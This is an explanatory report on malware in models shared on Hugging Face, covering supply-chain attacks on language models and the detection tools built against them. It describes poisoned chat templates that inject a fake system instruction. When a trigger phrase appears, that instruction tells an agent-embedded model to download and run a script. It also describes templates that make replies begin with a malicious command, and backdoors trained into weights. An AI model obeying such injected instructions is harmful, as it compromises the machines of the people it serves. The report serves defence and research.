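The largest search for such templates was by Malspark, a security project that also publishes a free tool for detecting them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day.

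Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) describes how Malspark examined 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, which held 2.56 million gigabytes of weights. Malspark read only the beginning and end of each GGUF file instead of downloading all the weights, and it analyzed 572,184 chat templates without running them. The researchers then reviewed the suspicious results by hand and removed security tests and research samples.

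Three of the five models came from an account called timdedid and were identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. When a user's message contained a certain common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to download a script from the internet and run it. This would work only if the model was part of an AI agent with permission to run commands. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that the model would also have to follow the instruction. Malspark could not recover the script, so nobody outside the campaign knows what it did.

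Malspark found five malicious models in 226,310 GGUF repositories, or about one in 45,000. *Canary*, another audit of GGUF models on Hugging Face, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 models, or about one in 7,700. The two audits may define "malicious" differently. Malspark left out research samples, for instance, while *Canary* counts templates that inject hidden instructions, suppress content or react to what the user typed. *Canary* reports no false positives, but that depends on its own judgment of which templates were malicious.

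### Unused space and labels given at upload

The other two models that Malspark found, from the account Mir2k, combined a poisoned template with a program hidden in the model file. A GGUF file starts with a header that lists the location of each block of weights. The loading software reads those blocks and ignores anything else, so an attacker can add a program to the file without affecting the model. Düzgün notes that the safetensors loader rejects files with extra data, because the weights listed in the header must exactly fill the rest of the file.

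A program in unused space does nothing until something extracts and starts it. In the Mir2k models, this took several steps:

1. On 22 and 24 November, the attacker uploaded two "uncensored" models with the hidden program inside. Their chat templates were still harmless.
2. On 26 November, the attacker replaced both templates. The new ones told the model to begin every reply with a command.
3. If a user copied the command and ran it, the command extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it.

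The program gave the attacker remote access to Windows computers. It could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. Loading the model did not start it.

ClamAV can recognize a known program inside another file, but it may never have examined these files. According to Hugging Face documentation cited by Cornelißen, the ClamAV scan is limited to files under 2 gigabytes. One of the two Mir2k models has nine billion parameters and would take up more than 2 gigabytes even if each parameter were compressed to two bits. The attacker had also disguised the program. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files in the Malspark researcher's tests.

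No scan on the day of upload could have found the poisoned templates, because they did not exist yet. Someone who saw a clean result on 24 November and downloaded the model two days later would have received a different file from the one the hub had scanned. A hub can rescan a model after every change, as some of Hugging Face's scanners do, but this helps only if the scanner can recognize a poisoned template. Looking up the new file in VirusTotal would not help much, because changing the template in a GGUF file changes the file's hash.

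Users can avoid later changes by always downloading one particular version. Cornelißen recommends recording the version and the file's hash, but adds that a matching hash shows only that a file has not changed, not that it is harmless. In this case, the versions from before 26 November already contained the hidden malware, but not the instruction that would have led users to start it.

### Behavior trained into the weights

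A model's weights can hide a stored program or a backdoor in the model's behavior. EvilModel, a 2021 study that Düzgün mentions, hid malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights. Like a program in unused space, this malware does nothing until other code extracts it. A backdoor changes how the model behaves when it receives a particular input.

Training a backdoor into a model adjusts many of its weights together, and the result is still a valid set of numbers. The file therefore contains no separate piece that a scanner could look for. To see the backdoor work, someone has to run the model on an input that triggers it.

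Random testing is unlikely to find the input that triggers a backdoor. If the trigger were a three-word sequence from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there would be a trillion possibilities, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 32 years. Good results on other questions would not rule out a backdoor either, since the model can behave normally without the trigger.

A poisoned template can produce much the same behavior with far less effort. According to the description of a 2026 conference talk published by OWASP (2026), a software security organization, such a lasting backdoor would normally require poisoned training data or edited weights. With a template, an attacker only has to add a few lines and redistribute the file. A template backdoor is also easier to remove, because a user can read the template and replace it, though this does not remove a backdoor in the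 weights.

The Malspark scan provides no evidence about how common backdoored weights are, because it examined templates and hidden data, not how models behave.

### Who published the model

A clean scan result does not show who published a file. Many programs download models from Hugging Face by full name, which consists of the publisher's account name and the model's name. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that when a publisher deletes an account, anyone can register the same account name and upload a different model under the old full name.

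This sometimes happens after a publisher moves its models to another account. Unit 42 gives the example of an invented company, DentalAI, whose model detects tooth decay. Another company buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so hospital software that uses the old name keeps working. An attacker then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a model with the same name as the original. The redirect stops, and the hospital's software downloads the attacker's model without any visible failure that would give someone a reason to check.

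If the publisher deletes its models without moving them, the software stops working until someone registers the name again, so users are more likely to notice that something has changed.

Unit 42 tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. Both still listed models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When the service ran the model, they gained access to the environment it was running in. They removed the harmful code after the tests. Unit 42 does not report what labels Hugging Face showed for these models.

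Google's service marked models with a green check, which meant only that Google had verified they could run on Vertex AI. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models whose publishers no longer exist. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could register, and some models on Kaggle with the same weakness.

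A scanner might have caught the reverse shells in these tests, but an attacker who takes over a trusted name could instead upload a safetensors file with backdoored weights. A "Safe" label on that file could correctly indicate that it contains no malicious code, but the user would still be running the attacker's model under the trusted name.

Other signs of trustworthiness are also easy to fake. Claw Times reports that a repository impersonating OpenAI contained malware. HiddenLayer found that most of the 667 accounts that had liked it appeared to be automatically generated, and that its count of 244,000 downloads may have been inflated. Local Model Watch reports that the Mir2k account created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected to appear, such as `Qwen4-27B`. Scanners had nothing to detect in these repositories, but the attacker may have planned to fill them when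 the real models came out.

### What the hub showed and how soon it acted

The recent cases came to light in different ways, and the published accounts often leave out what label users would have seen:

| Case | What the hub showed | Who noticed | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 models | Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners found no threat; final label not reported | Pluto Security | After complaints; exact time not reported |
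| AI agent's first model | Not reported | JFrog | Same day |
| AI agent's second model | No warning | JFrog | Same day |
| timdedid's three models | Not reported | Malspark | Within about a week of upload |
| Mir2k's two models | Not reported | Malspark | Within six days of the first upload |

Neither Faisal nor ThreatRoundup reports how the hub labeled the five Malspark models, whose files may have had a "Safe" label or none. The researcher's own tests make a warning seem unlikely, but they do not show what the hub displayed. More is known about the scan results for the fake Qwen2 model that Ali and Case found in March 2026, which was a pickle file and not part of the campaign that Pluto uncovered. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reports that each of the hub's scanners either showed "No issue" or still had the file in its queue after three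 days.

Outside researchers discovered all of these cases, but the hub's own scanners may catch similar attacks that go unreported, since security companies have little reason to write about malware that the hub has already flagged. The cases do show that experts can find things that automated scans miss. JFrog's researchers, for example, found that the AI agent's second model carried no warning, although Hugging Face uses JFrog's scanner.

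Pluto discovered the first wave of fake Qwen2 models because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope then removed the connected accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared a few days later. When Antipov's article came out on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked `qwen2-tiny`, but a copy from another account was still available.

People also kept downloading the Malspark models after their discovery. The models had 1,502 downloads at the time of the scan on 26 November, 2,428 a day later and 2,807 by 28 November, so nearly half of the downloads came after the scan. Some of these may have come from researchers investigating the files. Nobody knows how many computers the malware infected, although the headline of Malspark's report refers to more than 2,400 victims.

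Faisal reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November for violating its content policy, and Cornelißen confirmed the next day that they were no longer available. But one of timdedid's models was still on Ollama, where it had 173 downloads. Cornelißen compared its hash with the one Malspark had published and found that it was the same file.

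## Whether a "Safe" label creates false confidence

Hugging Face has labeled malicious files "Safe" when no scanner could read them, but a wrong label does harm only if somebody relies on it. False confidence means trusting a model more than its scan result justifies. Protect AI warned in 2024 that the hub's scans can provide "a false sense of security", and Digregorio and colleagues later reached the same conclusion. The argument needs three premises:

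1. Users take scanning, or a "Safe" label, as assurance that a model will not harm them.
2. This assurance goes beyond what the scanners checked.
3. Users therefore take less care than they otherwise would.

A small survey supports the claim that scanning reassures people. The word "Safe" implies more than the scanners check, but it is unclear how many users take it literally. No published study seems to have tested whether the label makes people less careful.

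### What practitioners reported

Digregorio and colleagues recruited people for their survey through social media and by contacting professionals directly, without telling them it was about security. Of the 62 people who completed it, the results cover only the 53 who had experience loading or sharing models. Their main field was machine learning or AI for 33, cybersecurity for nine, and a related field such as data science for 11.

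One question asked respondents whether their comfort would change if they loaded models from a hub such as Hugging Face, which has security scanners. Of the 53 respondents, 39 (73.6%) said they would be more comfortable.

Respondents also rated their comfort with four short Python scripts that load a shared model. Two used Keras and differed only in whether safe mode was on. The other two used PyTorch, with its weights-only setting on or off. This setting restricts the pickle loader to numerical data and a few basic types, so the user has to get the network's code separately. Respondents who were uncomfortable with a script could choose reasons from a list or write their own.

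| Script | Mean comfort (1 to 10) | Worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 (83.0%) |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 (15.1%) |
| PyTorch, weights-only off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 (52.8%) |
| PyTorch, weights-only on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 (24.5%) |

The researchers tested the change in comfort with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in participants' ratings by size and compares the increases with the decreases. If safe mode made no difference to comfort, a result at least as strong as the one for Keras would occur about three times in a billion (p = 3.14 × 10⁻⁹), and one at least as strong as the one for PyTorch about once in 185 times (p = 0.0054). The effect size, which can range from 0 to 1, was 0.87 for Keras and 0.42 for PyTorch.

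The names of the settings may explain part of the difference, since Keras's `safe_mode=False` sounds more dangerous than PyTorch's `weights_only=False`. With the settings off, both libraries can run an attacker's code, yet 44 people worried about this with Keras and only 28 with PyTorch. Google's security team conceded to the researchers that "safe mode" was "maybe a poor name". But respondents may also have known one library better, or disliked having to find the network's code themselves.

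Four of the nine security specialists still worried about code execution with safe mode on, compared with only four of the 44 other respondents. The other five specialists weren't worried, although Digregorio and colleagues found three ways around safe mode. Some of these may not have been public when the specialists answered.

### What the survey leaves open

Even if the 53 respondents were a random sample, the true share of practitioners who feel more comfortable because of hubs could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 84%. Because the respondents volunteered, the uncertainty is even greater. Digregorio and colleagues call the findings indicative rather than representative.

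The hub question did not test the "Safe" label, because respondents rated no labeled models. It also did not compare a hub that scans files with one that doesn't, and some people may trust Hugging Face because it is well known or their colleagues use it. The researchers call the effect of hub scanning significant, but they report a statistical test only for the loading settings.

The results for those settings have a similar weakness. Safe mode is on by default, so a script can leave the setting out, but none of the scripts did. The gap between 4.5 and 7.8 could mean that `safe_mode=True` reassured people, that `safe_mode=False` alarmed them, or both.

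It may also be reasonable for users to feel more comfortable, because safe mode is meant to block the best-known attack on Keras models, and a file that a high-recall scanner has passed is much less likely to be malicious than an unscanned one. To show false confidence, a study would have to find that users' comfort rises by more than the risk falls, or that it rises for files no scanner could read.

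Finally, comfort ratings don't measure what people actually do. Someone who rates a script eight out of ten for comfort may still run every new model on an isolated machine, and a person with a project due may load the model despite rating the script three.

### What people think the label covers

The "Safe" label can appear on files that no scanner could read, such as the two malicious Skops files. It also does not rule out a poisoned chat template or a backdoor in the weights. Digregorio and colleagues argue that calling a model "safe" after a scan is rarely accurate, and that hubs should describe scanning as an attempt to detect known threats.

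Whether a "Safe" label misleads users depends on how they interpret it. Someone who takes it to mean "no scanner reported a problem" has understood it correctly. The survey had no question about what respondents thought the label meant.

A few signs suggest that people overestimate scanning. In *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*, a Microsoft forum post, Ng (2025), who works at Microsoft, asked about a popular model that had no scan result: "Does this mean it is not safe to use?" The question suggests that Ng believed scanning separates safe models from unsafe ones, but a missing scan is not evidence either way.

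Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* contains a different mistake. It says that Hugging Face performs pickle scanning on all language models, but the import scan reads only pickle files, and many language models have none. Cloudsmith sells a service that companies can place between their developers and public model hubs. If a company that sells this kind of protection overstates what the scan covers, ordinary users probably overestimate it too.

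Siddiq and colleagues studied more than 600 developer discussions and found persistent confusion about running code from model repositories. This finding is about custom code rather than labels, but such confusion makes it less likely that most users know exactly what each scanner examines.

The companies' own publicity may add to the confusion. VirusTotal titled the announcement of its partnership with Hugging Face "Building Trust in AI Models", but in the text it promises only to help users understand potential risks.

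### How to test whether users take less care

Download counts for malicious models cannot show whether labels make people careless, because nobody knows how many people would have downloaded the same models without a label. Researchers could run an experiment to find out.

Researchers could build a copy of a hub's website and ask people who regularly load models to choose one for a task and get it running. To avoid making participants unusually cautious, they would not mention security until afterward. All the files would be harmless. Some would be in formats that the scanners can read and others would not. The researchers would randomly divide participants into three groups:

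- One group would see "Safe" on every file without a warning, whether or not a scanner could read it.
- Another would see "No known threats found" on files that a scanner had read and "Not examined" on the rest.
- A control group would see no labels.

The researchers would then record what participants did before loading a model. Participants might check who published it, read its list of imports, choose a safetensors version or run it in an isolated environment.

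If people who saw "Safe" took fewer precautions than the control group with files that no scanner could read, the label would have created false confidence. Taking less care with the other files would not prove this, because a scan does make them less risky. If the more precise labels led people to take more care with the unreadable files, Hugging Face could fix much of the problem by changing the wording. If all three groups behaved alike, the label would not matter much, however comfortable people said they felt.

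The experiment would need far more people than the survey. Suppose 30% of the control group took a certain precaution, compared with 20% of those who saw "Safe". To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 290 people in each of the three groups, or 870 in total.

Hugging Face could run a cheaper study by showing different wordings of the label to different visitors. It could compare how often each group opens the individual scanner results or switches to another file format, but it could not see what people do after downloading a model.

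### Software that relies on the label

Companies can write their trust in a label into software. Cloudsmith's post gives an example policy for deciding which Hugging Face models a company's developers may use. It blocks a model in two cases:

- The security scan is not marked "COMPLETE".
- The scan summary is anything other than "SAFE".

When a scan is unfinished, someone who sees no badge on the file may assume that it is fine, but the policy blocks the model until the scan is complete.

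The policy cannot correct a wrong "Safe" label, however. If the summary matches the hub's final label, the policy would have admitted the malicious Skops files. A person might have noticed that one scanner result for those files was "not a model". The policy uses only the summary, so a single error on the hub could affect every company that copied the example.

The policy could also block many harmless models. A third of the pickle-based files that Qin and colleagues checked had a "Caution" result, and the policy would reject the repositories containing those files if the summary reflects such results. Developers who need one of those models would have to ask for an exception or download it some other way.

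Cloudsmith suggests running PickleScan separately rather than relying on the hub's label alone. Its post also includes a second policy that blocks 16 file extensions, including `.pkl`, `.keras` and `.gguf`, but not `.skops` or `.py`. A malicious Skops file with a "Safe" label could therefore pass both policies, and so could a repository whose harmful code is in a Python script. A policy that allowed only safetensors files and a few known types of settings file would close both gaps but exclude more models.

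A clean result from a second scanner can also give false reassurance. In Cloudsmith's demonstration, PickleScan reported that a test model used `eval`, a function that runs text as code. ModelScan found nothing suspicious in the folder of downloaded models, which included the same one. The post does not explain why, but someone who had run only ModelScan would have seen no warning.

### Downloads that give no warning

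Protect AI reported in 2024 that people who loaded models through code got no warning, even if Hugging Face had marked the model unsafe. The same was true of datasets that ClamAV had flagged.

This does not appear to have changed. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, a guide to the company's download tool, did not mention scan results in its section on downloading. Users can do a trial run that lists the files and their sizes, but the guide's example shows no security information. The tool prints a yellow warning by default when a newer version is available, so displaying a warning about an unsafe file should not be technically difficult.

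Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* lists the errors that can stop a developer's program from downloading a repository. These errors cover problems such as a missing repository or access token, but not unsafe files.

The library does block downloads whose filenames could place a file outside the folder the user chose, according to NewReleases' *pypi huggingface-hub 1.31.0*. This check depends on the file's name, not on its scan result.

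Developers can look up a model's scan results through the huggingface_hub library, which added a repository's security status in an October 2024 update, according to NewReleases' *github huggingface/huggingface_hub v0.26.2*. But they have to know about the feature and write the check themselves. A program that rejects only models with a flagged file would also accept a model still waiting for its scan.

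Hugging Face's tools may give a warning that isn't in the documentation. Anyone could check this by downloading one of the harmless test files that the hub marks unsafe.

A download command can ask users to confirm that they trust a repository. Siddiq and colleagues note that PyTorch Hub, for example, can do this. Hugging Face could do the same only when a scan had found something, which would interrupt people less often.

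Without such a warning, only people who visit the page or request the scan results will learn that a particular file was flagged. Anyone who has heard that Hugging Face scans its files may feel more comfortable using them, even if they never check the results.

### Disclaimers and real protection

In its defense, Hugging Face has never promised complete safety, and it publishes a disclaimer about its pickle scan. It also explains that a cryptographic signature proves where a file came from but "does not guarantee that your file is safe". Siddiq and colleagues add that the hub's "verified" badges confirm an organization's identity and are not security audits.

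However, the disclaimer is in the documentation, while the label is on the model's page. Some users do find the disclaimer, like the person who answered CIRCL in *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, but that was after a warning had caused a problem. Someone who sees "Safe" has less reason to look for the disclaimer.

The scanners also catch many known threats. Protect AI reports that Guardian, a scanner it sells, alerted Hugging Face users to models affected by one of the Keras flaws before the flaw became public. Protect AI may have already known about the flaw, but users who heeded the alerts would still have benefited.

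Scanning can therefore make people safer overall even if it also makes them careless. Suppose that 100 people are each about to load a malicious file, and that their own checks would stop 20 of them. Suppose also that a scanner catches 56% of the files, as PickleScan did with the new uploads that Ali and Case found, and that everyone heeds its warnings. The table shows how many people would load a malicious file, assuming that their own checks work equally well on the files that the scanner misses:

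| | People keep checking | People stop checking |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner can read the files | 35 | 44 |
| No scanner can read the files | 80 | 100 |

When a scanner can read the files, people who use it and stop checking for themselves are still better off than careful people without a scanner. A "Safe" label offers no protection if no scanner can read the file, or if an attacker has already made sure that the file will pass. In those cases the label can only do harm, because people may stop checking when they see it.

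### Too many warnings

If most warnings are false, people may start to ignore all of them, including the correct ones. Security specialists call this alert fatigue.

Hugging Face's warnings could easily have this effect, since nearly all the "Unsafe" labels that researchers have examined on pickle files were false alarms. JFrog found one on a harmless file called `THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP.pkl`, where "FP" stands for false positive. An attacker could choose the same name for a malicious file.

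Direct evidence of alert fatigue among model users is hard to find. Digregorio and colleagues suggest that Guardian's warnings about harmless Keras layers may lead people to take its warnings less seriously, but they did not measure this. Mend, which sells a service that rechecks unverified warnings, claims in *Hugging Face Unsafe Models* that they cause "uncertainty in decision-making" at companies, but this does not show that companies ignore them.

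Nguyen and colleagues found a flagged sentiment classifier in 449 GitHub repositories. The developers may have ignored the warning, concluded that it was false or never seen it. The beginners who asked about the `training_args.bin` warning on Hugging Face's forum wanted to understand it, but people who ignore warnings are unlikely to post questions about them.

Many users may see too few warnings to grow tired of them. Fewer than a tenth of the popular repositories that Qin and colleagues examined contained a pickle file, so the rest could not have had a warning about one. People who often use pickle files, including fine-tuned YOLO models, are more likely to tire of the warnings.

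Researchers could test for alert fatigue with the same copy of a hub's website. Some participants would see a false warning on one of the first 20 models they looked at, and others would see false warnings on six. Everyone would then come across another flagged model that suited their task. If those who had seen six false warnings were more likely to load it, that would be direct evidence of fatigue. The researchers could also include "Not examined" labels, because people might start to ignore a label meant to correct false confidence if it appeared on thousands of harmless files.

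## Other ways to detect or contain malicious models

An alternative to scanning is to limit what any file can do, which removes the need to decide whether a particular file is malicious. For example, a loader that refuses to import functions for running commands will stop an attacker's file even if no scanner recognizes it. Such limits also break some harmless models. Most of the tools that researchers have measured handle only pickle files, so they don't stop attacks that use Python scripts, chat templates or backdoored weights.

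### Restricted loading in PyTorch

An ordinary pickle loader imports whatever function a file names. With PyTorch's `weights_only` setting, the loader accepts only names on a short allowlist, which covers some basic data types and PyTorch's own functions for rebuilding weights. Any other name stops loading with an error. PyTorch has used this setting by default since version 2.6. The invented bird model `birds.pt` would not load, because it uses `getattr`, which is not on the allowlist.

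*PickleBall*, which introduced a loader of the same name, also measured how often PyTorch's allowlist omits functions that real models use. The researchers took 1,500 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered their models only as pickle files, and compared the functions in each file with the allowlist. Of the 1,426 repositories they could analyze, 219 (15.4%), with a combined 79.6 million downloads in a month, had at least one model that PyTorch's restricted loader would refuse. Many of the missing functions came from major libraries such as NumPy and transformers.

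When a model fails to load because a function is missing from the allowlist, the user can add the function but has to judge whether that function is safe. The user can also turn the restriction off, and some libraries do this automatically. Flair, a library for analyzing text, turns it off because its own models need functions outside the list. Hugging Face's import scan also gave a warning for one Flair model with more than a million downloads. The researchers found that the model was harmless by reviewing its operations and then the library's source code, which few users would do.

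Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a flaw in the restricted loader that could let a crafted file corrupt memory and possibly run code even with the setting on. The setting gives less protection in versions before 2.10.0, which fixed the flaw.

### How PickleBall makes rules for each library

PyTorch's default allowlist is the same for every model. PickleBall creates a separate policy for each library, because a harmless file should need only the functions that rebuild that library's models. Suppose that a small library defines a class called `Model`, which contains a `Tensor`, a block of weights. PickleBall would protect a user in five steps:

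1. The user specifies that the file should contain a `Model`. PickleBall analyzes the library's source code without opening the file.
2. The code for `Model` has no special loading instructions. PickleBall therefore allows files to import `Model`, and looks up what it contains, which is a `Tensor`.
3. The code for `Tensor` does have special instructions, which are to call a function named `read_weights_to_tensor`. PickleBall allows files to import and call this function.
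4. Nothing is left to look up, so the policy is complete.
5. The user loads the file with PickleBall's replacement for the pickle loader. If the file asks for `os.system`, which runs operating-system commands, the loader supplies a placeholder that does nothing. Any attempt to use the placeholder causes an error.

PickleBall's placeholder lets it load harmless files that contain training leftovers the model never uses. For example, it loaded 17 of 18 Flair models in the researchers' test, while PyTorch's restricted loader loaded none.

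The full test had 84 malicious files and 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious files and loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), which gave the same output as they did with an ordinary loader. PyTorch's restricted loader also stopped all 84 malicious files but loaded only 157 of the harmless models (62.3%).

PickleBall's advantage over PyTorch's loader depends on which libraries a person uses. PyTorch's loader refused 95 harmless models, all from four libraries, and loaded every model from the other 12. PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95 but failed on two speech models that PyTorch's loader accepted. YOLO models accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, mostly because the files and the library's code used different names for the same component. The researchers chose libraries that define their own model classes, which probably explains why PyTorch's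 loader refused 38% of the models in this test but affected only 15% of the repositories in the survey.

Creating a policy took a median of 14 seconds per library, and the policies slowed loading by about 2%. However, the researchers first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand because their analysis software could not process it properly. Users also need to know which library a model belongs to, and a policy may need updating when the library changes. The researchers suggest that library developers publish a policy with each release, which would reduce the work for users.

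Ohayon and colleagues object that PickleBall relies on the library's source code being trustworthy, so its policy may permit an attack if the attacker has tampered with the library. That is true, but anyone using such a library is already running the attacker's code. A more serious limitation is that an attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way. PickleBall's developers knew of no such attack, and their policies allowed files to call only 61 to 64 functions, but they do not claim to have ruled one out.

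### Trail of Bits' allowlist

Trail of Bits added an allowlist for machine-learning models to Fickling in September 2025. A programmer turns it on with one line at the start of a program. Fickling then checks each import while a pickle file is loading and stops with an error if the import is not on the list. If the programmer is sure that a blocked file is safe, they can add its imports to the list.

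The company built the list from the imports in 3,000 pickle files from top Hugging Face repositories. An import qualified only if it could not do any of the following:

- run code or cause code to run
- read or change an object's attributes
- import or reach other Python objects
- start loading another pickle

Because `getattr` reads attributes, Fickling can't allow it by default and will block harmless YOLO models that use it unless the user makes an exception.

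Fickling caught every malicious file in the company's own test and passed 99% of the harmless ones, but it is unclear from the announcement whether the harmless files were separate from the 3,000 used to build the list. If they overlapped, the 99% is weak evidence of how Fickling would handle unfamiliar models. Independent tests found far more false alarms, though they may have used different settings.

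A later programming error disabled the allowlist in part of Fickling. *PYSEC-2026-2150* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of software flaws, lists versions up to 0.1.11 as affected. According to INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the check skipped every import, so the `fickling.load()` function could approve a malicious file and then run it. The one-line protection works differently, and neither entry describes it as affected. Such an error is hard for users to notice because harmless models still load normally.

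### Classifying files by their instructions

Ohayon and colleagues' scanner, SafePickle, lists a file's pickle instructions without running them and calculates what percentage of the total each type makes up. If 20 of a file's 1,000 instructions are REDUCE, which calls a function, REDUCE makes up 2%. A classifier trained on labeled files then uses these percentages, rather than the names of functions, to predict whether the file is malicious.

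SafePickle takes less than a millisecond per file and doesn't need a policy for each library. But when it flags a file, it cannot point to a suspicious function, so the user has little information for judging whether the warning is correct.

The researchers collected 727 files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious, and reported an F1 score of 90.01% for SafePickle, against 7.23% to 62.75% for existing scanners. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

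F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only if both precision and recall are high. A scanner that flags everything has perfect recall, but its F1 score will be low if most files are harmless.

SafePickle's published score of 90.01% seems to be calculated differently from the other scanners' scores of 7.23% to 62.75%. SafePickle's published detection rates fit a test on 146 of the files, in which it caught 14 of 16 malicious files and wrongly flagged 4 of 130 harmless ones. Those results give a precision of 78%, a recall of 87.5% and an F1 score of 82% for identifying malicious files. The published 90.01% matches the average of that F1 score and SafePickle's 98% score for identifying harmless files. The other scanners' scores measure only how well they identify malicious files, so they should be compared with SafePickle's 82%.

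SafePickle still comes out well ahead, but PickleScan surprisingly flagged all 648 harmless files in this test, compared with 7.5% of those in PickleBall's test set. Either the researchers' collection contained unusually many files that PickleScan flags, or something went wrong in the test.

SafePickle's precision and F1 score would also be much lower on a hub, where malicious files are rarer. They made up 11% of the collection, whereas Ali and Case found 390 malicious models per million on Hugging Face. With the same error rates on a million files, SafePickle would catch about 341 of the 390 malicious ones and wrongly flag nearly 31,000 harmless ones, giving a precision of 1.1% and an F1 score of about 2%. The estimate of false alarms is rough because it is based on four mistakes among 130 harmless files.

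SafePickle also did much worse on files from another source. Ohayon and colleagues trained it on their own collection, tested it on PickleBall's, and reported an F1 score of 81.22%, against 76.09% for PickleBall. But SafePickle wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless files and missed 7% of the malicious ones, while PickleBall blocked 20% of the harmless files and missed none of the malicious ones.

SafePickle's F1 score of 81.22% does not match these error rates, which give about 59% for malicious files, or 67% when averaged with the score for harmless files. PickleBall's 76.09% does match its own error rates. The comparison therefore does not show that SafePickle is better, and PickleScan scored higher than both, at 86.79%. When the researchers instead trained SafePickle on part of PickleBall's collection, it wrongly flagged only 4% of the harmless test files. It had apparently learned what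 harmless files look like in a particular collection, and a hub contains many kinds of models that neither collection includes.

### Examining what the code does

Qin and colleagues try to avoid false alarms by examining how a file uses a function. Their scanner, DITTO, has four steps:

1. It opens the file with the library's normal loader, but intercepts the pickle instructions before they run.
2. It works through the instructions and records any sensitive operations instead of carrying them out.
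3. It discards routine steps and keeps those connected with functions outside PyTorch's allowlist.
4. It gives the remaining steps to a language model, which judges whether they belong to the normal rebuilding of a model.

For one malicious file, DITTO reduced a record of 258 steps to two: importing `eval`, which runs text as code, and calling it on the attacker's text.

On a benchmark of 92 malicious and 959 harmless files, DITTO caught every malicious file in three separate runs and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of the harmless ones. On part of the same benchmark, PickleScan wrongly flagged 25.4% of the 697 harmless files it could read. At DITTO's rate, a hub with a million files would still get about 7,000 false alarms, and only about one warning in 20 would be correct. However, each warning comes with an explanation that a reviewer can check. Qin and colleagues built both the scanner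 and the benchmark, so an independent test might be less favorable.

Other tools run the model and watch what happens, as ModelTracer does. Ali and Case's ModelShield marks the start of each loading or running operation so it can link activity on the computer to the model that caused it. It looks for any of 195 harmful patterns, such as reading a private key and sending a similar amount of data to an outside address. Reading the key alone does not match the pattern. ModelShield takes about 12 seconds on a typical model.

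Ali and Case also tested DynaHug, which learns the normal activity of harmless models and flags anything unusual. It flagged all 252 harmless files in PickleBall's collection because it was trained on text-generation models and the collection contained many other kinds. SafePickle also worked badly on models unlike those it was trained on.

### Attacks stopped, models blocked and work for the user

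The table compares five tools on PickleBall's collection. Ohayon and colleagues counted the collection's files slightly differently. The table shows the version of SafePickle trained on other files.

| Tool | Malicious files stopped or flagged | Harmless files blocked or flagged | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 of 84 | 95 of 252 (38%) | Approve missing functions or find another version |
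| PickleBall | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20%) | Obtain or create a policy for each library |
| PickleScan | 79 of 84 | 16 of 252 (6%) | Judge warnings from function names |
| SafePickle | 93% of 82 | 39% of 255 | Judge warnings that name no function |
| ModelShield | 47 of 84 | 0 of 252 | Run each model in a monitored environment |

The two loaders stopped every attack, but this does not prove they would stop every new one. ModelShield's count is low partly because many of the test files do nothing harmful when they run.

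Blocking a harmless model disrupts users more than flagging it does. A user can ignore a false alarm and load the model anyway, but if the loader blocks the model, the user has to find a way around the restriction or give up on the model. Users in a hurry may switch the protection off.

Using a restricted loader first would greatly reduce the number of warnings that users have to judge. If PyTorch's loader accepts a file, a false alarm about one of its imports hardly matters, because the loader will not run anything outside its allowlist. Users would need a scanner's verdict mainly for files that the loader rejects, and about 85% of the repositories in the survey of popular pickle repositories contained no such files.

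Running a model on a separate machine that has no passwords, private files or internet connection limits the damage from any kind of malicious code, including Python scripts. This takes more work than changing a setting, and the protection ends when someone moves the model to a machine with real data.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Loading a safetensors file runs no pickle instructions, so none of the attacks in these tests would work, and users do not need a policy or scanner to check the file's imports. But they still need code that defines the network, and Digregorio and colleagues point out that getting it from an untrusted source brings back the risk of arbitrary code execution. Safetensors also does not protect against poisoned chat templates, flaws in how software reads configuration files, or backdoors in the weights.

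ONNX, another format, needs no separate network code because it describes the whole model as a series of predefined operations. This makes arbitrary code execution unlikely, but some models need operations that ONNX does not have. The format is also better suited to running a finished model than to training it further.

Many publishers keep the old pickle file after converting a model to safetensors. In March 2025, repositories with both formats had about 1.7 billion downloads a month, according to *PickleBall*. The safetensors copy protects only people whose software loads it instead of the pickle.

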